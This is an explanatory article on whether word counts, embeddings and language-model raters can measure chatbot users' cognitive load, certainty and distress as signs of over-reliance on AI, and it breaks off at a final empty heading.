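# Monitoring over-reliance on AI through text-based measures of users' mental state

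## Over-reliance, users' mental states and what makes a measure valid

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or deferring to the system when doing so harms one's own interests. Researchers studied over-reliance on older machines long before chatbots existed. A 1997 typology distinguished misuse of automation, relying on it too much, from disuse, ignoring it when it would have helped. People now also over-rely on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in law, medicine, programming and private life. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe how lawyers unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had made up.

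Companies that run chatbots have the text of many conversations, but they seldom know which answers were wrong, and users rarely say that they are relying too much on the system. One proposal is for a program to estimate the user's mental state (what the person feels or thinks at that moment) from what they type, and for the operator to treat certain states as a warning of over-reliance. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a framework for governing conversations between people and AI agents, takes this approach. It claims that conversation text alone is enough to estimate a user's cognitive load, emotional trajectory, sense of urgency and level of dependency.

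### A pasted error

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks a chatbot how long it must keep its donation records. The chatbot answers fluently but gives the wrong number of years. The treasurer types "great, can you make it a bit shorter?", copies the shorter version into the charity's handbook and closes the window.

In this version, probably nothing the treasurer typed could have revealed the problem. Suppose instead that the treasurer had typed "hm, I thought it was longer than that, are you sure?", received a confident yes and pasted the answer anyway. That message would have shown doubt. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, saw this pattern in an experiment that planted errors in a chatbot's answers. Some of the participants who over-relied most hesitated, asked a follow-up question and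 then adopted the false information. But a treasurer who went off to look up the rule could have typed the same doubtful message, and one who had already looked it up could have typed the cheerful one. The log also lacks the two facts needed to identify over-reliance, the correct retention period and whether the treasurer pasted the answer. Liu and colleagues had this kind of information because they knew the errors in advance and recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting along with the conversation.

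### Counting over-reliance

Over-reliance is a behaviour. Where the right answers are known, it has a simple rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, and a count of all accepted answers can rank users in the wrong order. Suppose two people each receive 50 answers, 10 of them wrong. The first accepts all 40 correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which is 44 answers in total and an over-reliance rate of 40 per cent. The second accepts 20 of the correct answers and all 10 wrong ones, which is only 30 answers in total but an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent.

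Even the proper rate is an approximation, because a person may have held the same wrong belief before asking. Some researchers therefore collect answers before and after the advice. They then report the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, or the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, gets 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ordinary chat logs rarely contain the first answer.

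Ibrahim and colleagues also note that an LLM's answer can be partly right, and that advice about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to compare it with. For such cases they suggest defining over-reliance by outcome, as relying on the model and failing to reach the desired result. This definition catches harms that the simple rate misses. But it also counts people who followed sensible advice and had bad luck, so it needs a comparison with what would have happened without the AI.

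### Trust, frequent use and emotional dependence

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something because one expects good things of them. It can lead to reliance, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort. The treasurer might distrust chatbots and still paste in the answer because the handbook is due at five o'clock.

Frequency of use also differs from over-reliance. A programmer who consults an LLM every ten minutes and tests every line has an over-reliance rate near zero, while someone who asks one medical question a year and follows a wrong answer has a rate of 100 per cent. Survey research on dependence makes a similar distinction. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) reports daily usage separately from its dependence score and warns against reading even a high score as addiction or harm. *Companionship-oriented conversational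 AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) observes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role for the chatbot in managing emotion.

Emotional dependence means needing an AI for comfort or daily functioning, with distress when it is unavailable. A person can be emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot that never gives a wrong answer, and the treasurer over-relied without any attachment. The literature does not always distinguish emotional dependence from over-reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, uses "overreliance" for emotional engagement as well. Over-reliance on an output has a clear threshold, which is that the output was wrong or harmful and the user accepted it. The paper acknowledges that emotional engagement has no equivalent, since nobody can say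 how much comfort from an AI is too much, and instead looks for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications on conversational AI and concluded that trust, reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence are labels for different processes. Yan graded 16 of the 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

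Researchers also dispute whether attachment to a chatbot ever amounts to dependence or addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In classic attachment theory, a bond has four functions: a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, explores the world from it as a secure base, and suffers on separation. The team compared 12 original studies of robots and chatbots with definitions this strict and found that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One weakness of the review is that its original search logs did not survive, so the team had to rebuild the set of studies, which it does not present as exhaustive. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues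 (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the addiction label on similar grounds. They count at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use, and ask for convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control before anyone calls heavy use addictive.

On the other side, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries describing addictive chatbot use and sorted the cases into escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue from early clinical observations that behavioural addiction is a useful framework. Posts by people who already consider themselves hooked can establish that the experience exists, but not how common it is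 or whether a clinician would consider it an addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a scoping review, notes that no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. At least for now, the critics of the word "addiction" have the stronger argument. Anyone building a monitor therefore has no agreed standard for emotional dependence to check scores against.

### Why load, certainty and distress

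Cognitive load is how much of a person's limited working memory and attention a task takes up. Checking an answer also uses working memory and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues reason that when a task demands more than people can process, they may accept the model's output without checking it. Liu and colleagues add that LLMs produce large amounts of new text quickly, which makes checking take more effort and encourages readers to mistake length and fluency for accuracy. If they are right, a user who is overloaded when an answer arrives is less likely to catch any errors in it.

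The case for measuring certainty rests on the idea that people decide whether to rely on advice by comparing how likely the system is to be right with how likely they are to be right themselves. A user who writes "I know nothing about charity law" expresses low certainty about themselves, while one who writes "perfect, that settles it" expresses high certainty about the answer. Either user might then paste the answer uncritically, but a single scale of certainty would put them at opposite ends. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording users' confidence in their final answer, because it can rise with reliance and exceed their accuracy.

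The proposal connects distress to over-reliance mainly through emotional dependence. When Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic roleplay feature, users on a Reddit forum wrote of grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that they may not be clinically diagnosable. Such distress could indicate that a person needs the system. Its link to accepting wrong advice is less direct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment could also increase reliance on AI for factual tasks, but they leave the relationship to future research.

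### Four inferences

To get from the treasurer's typing to a verdict on the chatbot, a monitor has to make four inferences.

1. **Text to score.** A program turns the typed words into a number.
2. **Score to state.** The operator reads the number as cognitive load, certainty or distress.
3. **State to over-reliance.** The operator takes the state as a sign that the user is accepting wrong advice, or will.
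4. **Over-reliance signal to a decision about an AI system.** The company adds up the signal over many conversations and uses the total as an alignment metric, a number for judging whether a deployed system serves its users' interests. It then keeps, changes or withdraws the system.

*Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* shows what the move from text to score can look like. Its load score combines the average length of the user's messages, the frequency of phrases such as "wait" and "let me rephrase", and the delay between messages, which comes from the session log and not from the words. After each message the program updates the score:

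new load = α × current signal + (1 − α) × previous load

The constant α, 0.3 by default, sets how fast the score reacts. If the treasurer's load is 0.20 and the next message produces a signal of 0.80, the new load is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.38. The arithmetic is sound for any value of α, and according to the framework, the default still needs empirical calibration.

Any step from here can go wrong. The treasurer may have typed "wait" in a question about the wait for a permit. A long message may contain a pasted paragraph and reflect no mental effort. A user may be under heavy load because they are checking carefully. Messages to a chatbot that attracts people with hard problems will show more signs of load than messages to one that people use for recipes, regardless of which chatbot gives better advice.

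### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists met the same difficulty with personality tests, because they had no direct measure of anxiety or rigidity to compare scores against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A single test can support several inferences, some valid and others not. They add that when a prediction fails, any step in the reasoning may be wrong. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended the principle to how scores are used. He held that validity concerns both what scores mean and the actions people base on them. Evidence about a score's meaning may also need to be supplemented by separate evidence that the score is relevant and useful for the purpose at hand.

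This applies to the load score above. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* bases its claim about text on GazeMind, a system that estimates cognitive load with hardware sensors and supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Even if GazeMind works well, it supports inferring load from sensor readings, so inferring load from message length and the word "wait" needs separate evidence.

Messick names two ways in which a score can fail to measure what it is meant to, and both can occur in the same score. The score may cover too little of what it is meant to measure, as when a load score based on long messages misses an exhausted user who types "ok". It may also reflect something unrelated, as when the delay between messages grows because the user has answered the door.

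### The basic statistics

**Measurement reliability** is how consistently a measure gives the same score when repeated on the same material. An LLM that rates the distress in a message as 7 out of 10 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon has poor reliability. A program that counts words from a fixed list is reliable because it always returns the same number for the same message, but the list may contain the wrong words for measuring distress.

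**The correlation r** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such relationship. Each score is first expressed as a distance above or below the group average, in units of the typical spread. r is the average product of each person's two distances. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, r = 0.30 means that someone in the upper half on one measure has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. At r = 0.70, the chance is about 75 per cent.

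If a text score is connected with over-reliance only through a mental state, it correlates with over-reliance more weakly than the state correlates with either of them. Suppose that such a score correlates at 0.50 with cognitive load, and that load correlates at 0.40 with over-reliance. The expected correlation between score and over-reliance is then 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, which raises the 50 per cent to about 56.

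A measure has **convergent validity** if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. In an illustration by Cronbach and Meehl, a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is. A measure has **discriminant validity** if it is distinct from measures of different things. The same test might instead be measuring academic ambition, but this is unlikely because it hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims. Discriminant validity is already a problem in research on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) notes that some scales of AI dependence may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, the need for a tool to get work done.

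**Criterion validity** is a measure's agreement with an independent standard, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a correlation of 0.50 between the anxiety test and how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. They also warn that a criterion may be no better than the test, giving the example of a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. For over-reliance, the natural criterion is whether the person accepted advice known to be wrong.

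**AUC** (area under the curve) applies when the criterion is a yes or no. It is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the scores are 8 and 5 for two users who over-relied, and 6, 3 and 2 for three who did not. There are six ways to pair a user who over-relied with one who did not. The user who over-relied has the higher score in five of them, all except 5 against 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which is how common over-reliance is among the people being screened, so an operator cannot work out from AUC alone what share of the alarms will be false.

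**Between-person** evidence shows how people differ from one another, while **within-person** evidence shows how one person changes over time. Suppose one user writes 6 hedging words per hundred on an easy day and 8 under heavy load, while another writes 1 and 3. Load adds two hedging words per hundred for each user, but an alarm set at 5 would go off every day for the first and never for the second. Detecting when a particular user is overloaded requires evidence that the score rises and falls with that person's load, which a study that scores a thousand people once each cannot provide.

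## How word-counting dictionaries score a text

A dictionary method scores a text by the share of its words that appear on a fixed list. The number of hedging words per hundred in the example above is one such score. The most widely used dictionary program in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which grew out of research in the 1990s on how language relates to physical and mental health. The current version, LIWC-22, sorts more than 12,000 words, word stems, phrases and emoticons into over 100 categories.

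### Building the lists

Some categories are grammatical and nearly complete, since English has three articles and grammar books list the pronouns and prepositions. A category such as anxiety has no natural boundary, so people have to decide what belongs in it. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure for the previous version. Judges first proposed words for each category. Between four and eight judges then rated how well each word fitted, and a word stayed only if a majority agreed. The team also dropped words that hardly anyone used and reviewed words that tended not to occur with others in their category.

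Agreement among judges establishes that "nervous" is a word about anxiety, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether people who type it are anxious.

### From words to a percentage

LIWC splits a text into words and looks up each one in turn. Some entries are stems ending in an asterisk, which match any continuation, so "worr*" would catch "worry", "worried" and "worrying". A word can belong to several categories ("celebrate" counts as both positive emotion and achievement) and adds one to each. The score is then

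category score = 100 × matched words ÷ all words

In the example given in LIWC's *How It Works*, a speech of 1,000 words with 50 positive emotion words scores 5.0.

LIWC-22's relevant categories for distress are anxiety, sadness and the broader negative tone, which includes words such as "wrong" that express judgement without naming a feeling. Its categories for certainty are certitude ("definitely") and tentativeness ("maybe"). The closest category to cognitive load is cognitive processes, a list of over 1,000 entries meant to measure whether someone is actively working through information. It includes words about causes, insights and distinctions, and every word in certitude and tentativeness. A user can therefore raise this score by sounding sure or unsure, and neither is strong evidence of how full the user's working memory is.

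Suppose the charity treasurer types, "I'm worried the deadline is wrong. Maybe I should check the charity rules again, but you are definitely the expert." The message has 20 words. A shortened version of the real word lists is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Category | Matched words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | worried | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Sadness | none | 0% |
| Negative tone | worried, wrong | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
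| Tentativeness | maybe | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Certitude | definitely | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |
| Cognitive processes | maybe, should, but, definitely | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |

The treasurer is unsure about the deadline but certain of the chatbot's expertise, a combination that ought to worry an operator. The certitude and tentativeness scores are equal, but the counts do not record what each word refers to, so the treasurer could seem ambivalent about a single thing.

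### The "analytic thinking" score

LIWC-22 also offers four summary measures that combine several categories. The one closest to this subject is analytic thinking, which originated in a study of university applicants. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, ran LIWC on more than 50,000 admissions essays by 25,975 students and counted only function words, the small grammatical words that hold sentences together. Students who used many articles and prepositions tended to use fewer of the other kinds. The team turned this pattern into an index, with each term a percentage of all words:

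index = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

The formula adds 30 only to keep most scores above zero. At the average word rates in the essays, the index is about 16. High scorers wrote formally about categories of things, and low scorers told personal stories. The index correlated at 0.18 to 0.20 with grades in each of the four years of college. Adding the index to a prediction based on entrance-test scores and class rank explained about another one per cent of the variation in grades.

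That is modest evidence about a style of writing that universities reward, but not about load, because the researchers didn't vary how hard the applicants had to think or measure how overloaded they felt. The index is also sensitive to small wording changes in short texts. If the treasurer had written "our charity rules" instead of "the charity rules", replacing an article with a personal pronoun, the index would have fallen by 10 points. In an essay of average length, 558 words, the same swap would lower it by about 0.4 points.

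### Where counting goes wrong

Dictionaries count a word regardless of its context, so they count some words that don't express the listed emotion. *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 1,000 Facebook posts containing words from LIWC's older positive and negative emotion lists. Three judges decided whether each word contributed the listed emotion to its sentence, and by majority vote it did in 70.4 per cent of cases. The judges were lenient, accepting even the "happy" in "Happy New Year".

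The team then sorted about 100 of the failures by cause. In 38, the word had a different sense, and in 15 it was a different part of speech, as when "play" meant a performance at a theatre. Another 16 were negations such as "don't be afraid to fail", and 6 expressed a wish for the feeling, which suggests that the writer lacked it. Five came from word stems, such as "numb*", which was meant to match words about numbness but also matched "number". Clear sarcasm appeared only among the remaining, less common causes. It may matter more in conversations with a chatbot, where a user who has just caught an error might write "great, wrong again" and the dictionary would count "great" as a positive word.

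Technical meanings are especially likely to cause scoring errors because so much chatbot use is technical. The stem "kill*" was among the most frequent negative emotion entries in the Facebook posts, and programmers routinely ask how to kill a process. A text's subject can also distort its score. *Investigating the Readability and Linguistic, Psychological, and Emotional Characteristics of Digital Dementia Information* (Engineer, Kot and Dixon, 2023) applied LIWC to articles, websites and blogs about dementia, and the negative-tone words included "death", "depression" and "impairments". A nurse who asks for a summary of such an article has to use the same words, even if the nurse is calm.

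Dictionaries also count words that describe somebody else's feelings. A user who wants help with a caption for a friend's wedding photo may type "you look so happy", which raises the user's positive emotion score even though the words describe the friend. Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022) point out in *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19* that this can even help when the aim is to track a whole population, because users then report on people who are not on the platform. When the aim is to monitor one user, counting other people's feelings is an error.

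Pasted and automatic text can distort a score more than any single misread word. An earlier team used LIWC on messages sent to American pagers on 11 September 2001 and found that anger rose steadily through the day. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the same messages for LIWC's anger words and found 16,624 of them. Of these, 5,974 (35.9 per cent) came from nearly identical notices to one pager about rebooting a machine, each containing the word "CRITICAL". Removing those notices reduced the correlation between time of day and anger words per message from 0.84 to 0.20. Chatbot users often paste error logs, contracts and other people's emails, and a monitor that counts the whole prompt will score those words as the user's own.

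LIWC's developers acknowledge such errors but argue that they seldom matter. Their example is "mad", which is on the anger list but can express joy, as in "he's mad for her". They reason that a joyful writer will use other positive words and few other angry ones, so the overall score will still be accurate. This argument holds for scattered mistakes in a long text, but not when the mistakes all skew the score in the same direction, as when a programmer repeatedly uses "kill" to mean ending a process.

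Estimates of how often a match is correct differ widely. In a breast cancer support group, Bantum and Owen (2009), in *Evaluating the validity of computerized content analysis programs*, found that LIWC caught 88 per cent of the emotion words, but only 31 per cent of its matches conveyed the intended emotion. They still preferred it to the other program they tested. Bantum, McDonnell and Owen (2020), in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, later compared three versions of LIWC with human coders. The 2007 and 2015 versions, which have bigger word lists, over-identified emotion more than the 2001 version, which matched the coders best.

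Hunter and Grant (2025) checked LIWC-22's coding by hand in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis of large online datasets* and found the opposite weakness. In 2,771 words from eight users of a white nationalist forum, 97 per cent of the program's negative emotion matches were correct, but it found only 59 per cent of the words that belonged in the category. For auxiliary verbs, one of the components of analytic thinking, about half the matches were wrong, mostly because the program counted "have" and "be" when they were main verbs. The sample is tiny (32 negative emotion matches) and the forum unusual, so the exact percentages may not apply to other texts. All of these checks compared LIWC with a reader's judgement of the words, not with the writers' own reports of how they felt.

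### Short messages

Even a perfect word list would give unreliable scores for a typical prompt, because the prompt is so short. Suppose that 1.5 per cent of the words a person writes are anxiety words, and treat each word as an independent draw. A 20-word message cannot score between 0 and 5 per cent. It has about a 74 per cent chance (0.985^20) of containing no anxiety words and scoring 0, while a single anxiety word gives it a score of 5 per cent, more than three times the person's real rate.

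The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the underlying rate. For a rate p and a text of n words, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Words in text | Chance of no match | Score from one match | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 5% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 47% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 22% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

At 20 words, the error is nearly twice the quantity being measured. If a person became anxious enough to double their rate of anxiety words to 3 per cent, an alarm triggered by any such word would catch 46 per cent of their anxious messages, but it would also go off on 26 per cent of their calm ones. The AUC, with ties counting half, would be about 0.61. If the calm and anxious samples were each 500 words long, it would be about 0.95. Real messages are probably noisier than this because words come in clusters. Someone who mentions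 a worry tends to mention it again in the next sentence.

Empty categories are common. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), a study of language in depression, includes a Chinese collection with a median of 68 words or word-pieces per participant. In that collection, an average of 43 per cent of the LIWC categories were zero for each participant. Some of these zeros may reflect gaps in the Chinese dictionary, which covered only about 82 per cent of the words.

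LIWC's developers give only loose advice on text length. They recommend "a certain degree of skepticism" towards any text with fewer than 25 to 50 words and describe 10,000 words as far more reliable than 100. For very short texts, such as the single word "Stop", LIWC leaves some of the summary measures blank. It still computes category percentages, so the treasurer's 5 per cent for anxiety would appear in the output with no sign that it is less reliable than a score from a novel.

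An operator can pool messages to get more words. Twenty-five prompts of 20 words make 500, and the standard error drops to half a point. But those prompts may cover a week, and the pooled score is then an average over that week. It could help to compare users, but it could not show that the treasurer was anxious when the wrong retention period arrived, which is when a warning would have been useful.

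Length also affects internal consistency, the degree to which the items in a measure rise and fall together. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and often reaches 0.8 for questionnaires. The eight function-word categories used to measure analytic thinking reached 0.71. For a category such as anxiety, the LIWC-22 manual treats each word on the list as an item and computes alpha in two ways, from how often each word occurs and from whether it occurs at all. Using how often each word occurs gives lower values. According to the manual, consistency is lower in writing than in questionnaires because a person who has said something once has little reason to say it again in other words. That is a fair defence of low values, but high values would not prove much either, since words can occur together because they share a topic.

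Consistency from one text to the next is even weaker. Each applicant in the admissions study wrote two essays, and the rates of function-word categories in the two essays correlated at only 0.22 to 0.40, even though function words are among the most common in English and the essays were several hundred words long. Sampling noise and the difference in topic between the essays both lowered the correlations, and any two prompts to a chatbot usually differ in topic too.

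### What counting does well

A dictionary needs no labelled training examples, can score millions of messages at very little cost, and always gives the same text the same score. If a company's anxiety score rises between March and April while the software and word lists stay fixed, the change must come from what people typed.

People can also trace each score to the words behind it. Pury found the rebooting machine with a spreadsheet's search function. Hunter and Grant downloaded the word lists, highlighted the matches in the text and discovered that LIWC had missed a racial slur because the dictionary entry was misspelled. Metzler and colleagues contrast word counting with deep learning models, which take word order and context into account but make it hard to explain why a text received its label. Being easier to trace does not show that word counts add any accuracy once such a model is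 available.

LIWC's summary measures are less open than its category percentages. Its developers keep the current formulas proprietary and refer users to the published research behind them. Hunter and Grant left these measures out of their check because they could not see how the categories were weighted. An operator who wants outsiders to be able to audit a score would do better to report the category percentages and the number of words each is based on.

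## How embeddings and language models score a text

A dictionary is likely to miss the anxiety in "My stomach drops every time I open that folder" because the sentence contains no obvious anxiety word. An embedding may capture it by representing the meaning of a word or text as a list of numbers, often several hundred. A program learns these numbers from large amounts of language, and words used in similar contexts, such as "nervous" and "jittery", end up with similar numbers. Static embeddings give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs. Contextual embeddings take the surrounding words into account, so "kill" can have different numbers in a threat and in a question about a computer process.

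Neither kind of embedding contains a number that measures anxiety or certainty, so turning its several hundred unlabeled numbers into a score for either one takes a further step.

### Learning a score from questionnaires

One way is to collect texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire, and then look for weights that turn each person's embedding into their questionnaire score:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

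Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the embedding and the b's are the weights. With 768 numbers, a common length, and only 200 people, a program could find weights that reproduce every training score exactly and still fail on anyone new. Ridge regression, a standard remedy, chooses the weights that minimise

sum of (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of b²

where λ sets the penalty for large weights. Researchers then test the predictions on people whose data they kept out of the training. If the target is a yes or no, such as a score above a clinical cut-off, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

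Every training text must be paired with a questionnaire completed by its writer, and the questionnaire limits what the score can mean. The PHQ-8, a common depression questionnaire, covers the past two weeks. A regression trained on it can at best distinguish people who have had a bad two weeks from people who have not. Using the score to follow the charity treasurer's mood from one message to the next would require evidence that it tracks changes within the same person.

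An auditor can read the regression's weights but learns little from them, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no labels. The regression also uses anything in the text that correlates with the questionnaire score. If the depressed people in the training data happened to be out of work more often, talk of job applications would raise the predicted depression score, and an operator could easily miss this.

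### Whether word counts add anything to embeddings

Dictionary scores are traceable, so an operator might want to use them alongside embeddings. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, a July 2026 study whose authors include Ryan Boyd, a co-developer of LIWC-22, tested whether LIWC scores improve predictions that already use embeddings. It used five collections of recorded speech with transcripts, two in English and three in Chinese, with a total of 777 participants. In each, a classifier sorted participants into depressed and not depressed.

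Adding LIWC scores can change a classifier's performance for reasons unrelated to what the words indicate about the person. The team therefore compared the real scores with three substitutes. A rotated version mixed the categories into new combinations, which kept almost all the information but left no separate score for categories such as "anxiety" or "negations". A shuffled version gave each participant somebody else's LIWC profile. A random version drew each category score separately from the values in the data. If the classifier performs better with real scores than with shuffled ones, the real scores must contain information about the particular participant.

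The team measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the two groups' F1 scores. A group's F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the classifier's labels for that group that are right and recall is the share of the group that it finds. The maximum macro-F1 is 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5 when the groups are equal in size. The table shows how much better or worse the classifiers did with the real LIWC scores. WhiSPA is a speech embedding trained to reflect the meaning and psychological content of speech.

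| Real LIWC scores compared with | Added to speech and transcript embeddings | Added to WhiSPA |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC scores | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated scores | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Shuffled scores | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random scores | +0.006 | −0.003 |

The team had specified these eight comparisons in advance, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference, 0.024, came mostly from one English collection.

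However, the test could not have produced a significant result. It treated each collection as one observation and calculated how often randomly flipping the signs of the five differences would give an average at least as large. Five signs have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. In the first column, the comparisons with shuffled and random scores both reached that minimum because the real scores did better in all five collections. A small contribution from LIWC is therefore quite possible. When the team applied the same procedure to the transcript embeddings, the real ones outperformed the shuffled ones by 0.082, about ten times the LIWC difference, but that result was not significant after correction either.

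An operator who already uses embeddings thus has little reason to expect better predictions from adding LIWC. Dictionaries may still be useful on their own, since word counts might add nothing only because they carry much the same information as embeddings. The study also reduced each participant's whole recording to one set of numbers, so it cannot show whether word counts track changes in a person during a conversation. The transcript embeddings alone were not very accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 to 0.64 depending on the collection, averaged over eight types of classifier.

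### Projecting a text onto a line

Semantic projection scores a text without using questionnaires. Researchers choose two sets of anchor words with opposite meanings, draw a line through the embedding space from one set to the other, and measure how far along it a text lies. In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, Deng and Li (2026) used their version, the Word Embedding Projection Approach, to measure goals and self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can succeed) in posts by 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app. One of their lines runs from words such as "fatigue" and "stress" to words such as "vitality" and "energy".

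Let P be the average embedding of the positive anchor words, N the average for the negative ones and T the average for the words in the text. Then

axis = (P − N) ÷ length of (P − N)

score = T · axis

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and an operator wanted an axis from calm to anxious. If the anxious anchors average (3, 2) and the calm ones average (0, −2), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives the axis (0.6, 0.8). A message whose words average (1, 0.5) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

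The message is close to neutral, although its score looks clearly anxious. On the same scale, the anxious anchors score 3.4 and the calm ones −1.6, so the midpoint is 0.9. Deng and Li describe zero as the neutral point, yet their scores for "mastery experience", which runs from failure to success, were all positive, from 1.07 to 3.76 after they capped the most extreme values. Unless the app's users almost never wrote about failing, a positive score there does not mean that success outweighed failure. It is safer to compare scores with one another than with zero.

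The method needs a large body of text from the setting being studied, to train the embeddings, and people who can choose good anchors. Deng and Li started with 260 candidate words and kept 232 after three digital health specialists judged them. The method is easier to inspect than a regression because the score is the average of the individual words' positions on the line. An auditor can list which words pushed the score up or down, but not why the embedding puts a word where it does. Averaging also discards word order, so "worried, not calm" scores the same as "calm, not worried". Deng and Li's cleaning step may have removed negation altogether, because it deleted one-character words and the usual Chinese word for "not" (不) is a single character.

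The three specialists also coded 536 posts that described bodily or emotional states. The projection scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their codes (a rank correlation uses only the order of the scores). The correlation for a dictionary made from the same anchor words was 0.16, largely because the dictionary matched fewer than one post in ten. It was a weak baseline, far smaller than LIWC's lists, but the comparison shows how much an embedding helps with short texts.

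The scores were worse at telling related ideas apart. Mastery experience correlated at 0.96 with "social persuasion", which is meant to capture encouragement from other people, so discriminant validity was very poor. The link with behaviour was small. When a user's goal-commitment score rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the user exercised about 7 per cent longer the following week, or roughly one extra minute.

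Deng and Li interpret the scores as "expressed psychological salience", meaning how strongly the language reflects an idea, and "not direct observations of latent psychological states". A treasurer who asks the chatbot to draft a leaflet about stress among volunteers would score as stressed, whatever their own mood. Deng and Li recommend the method for describing groups and say that its use on individuals needs further validation.

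### Giving a language model a rubric

The operator sends a large language model (LLM) the conversation and a rubric, such as "rate from 1 to 7 how sure the user is of their own answer". A second rubric can be used to rate how sure the user is of the chatbot. Word counts could not separate these two kinds of confidence in the treasurer's message about the deadline. An LLM can in principle also handle the leaflet, because the operator can instruct it to ignore quoted text and requests about other people.

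The model assigns a probability to each possible rating s and normally draws one of them at random. Over many runs the average approaches

expected rating = sum of s × p(s | rubric, text)

If the probabilities are 20 per cent for a 5, 50 per cent for a 6 and 30 per cent for a 7, the expected rating is 6.1, but half of runs return a 5 or a 7. A setting called temperature controls how random each rating is.

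A language-model rater needs no labelled examples to produce scores, so it is quick to set up and tempting to use unchecked. It is also the least transparent method, because the company that made the model may not disclose the training data and there is no list of weights showing how the rubric was turned into a score. An update to the model can also change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists stability over repeated measurements among the problems that researchers have hardly explored.

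### Whether a rater repeats its own scores

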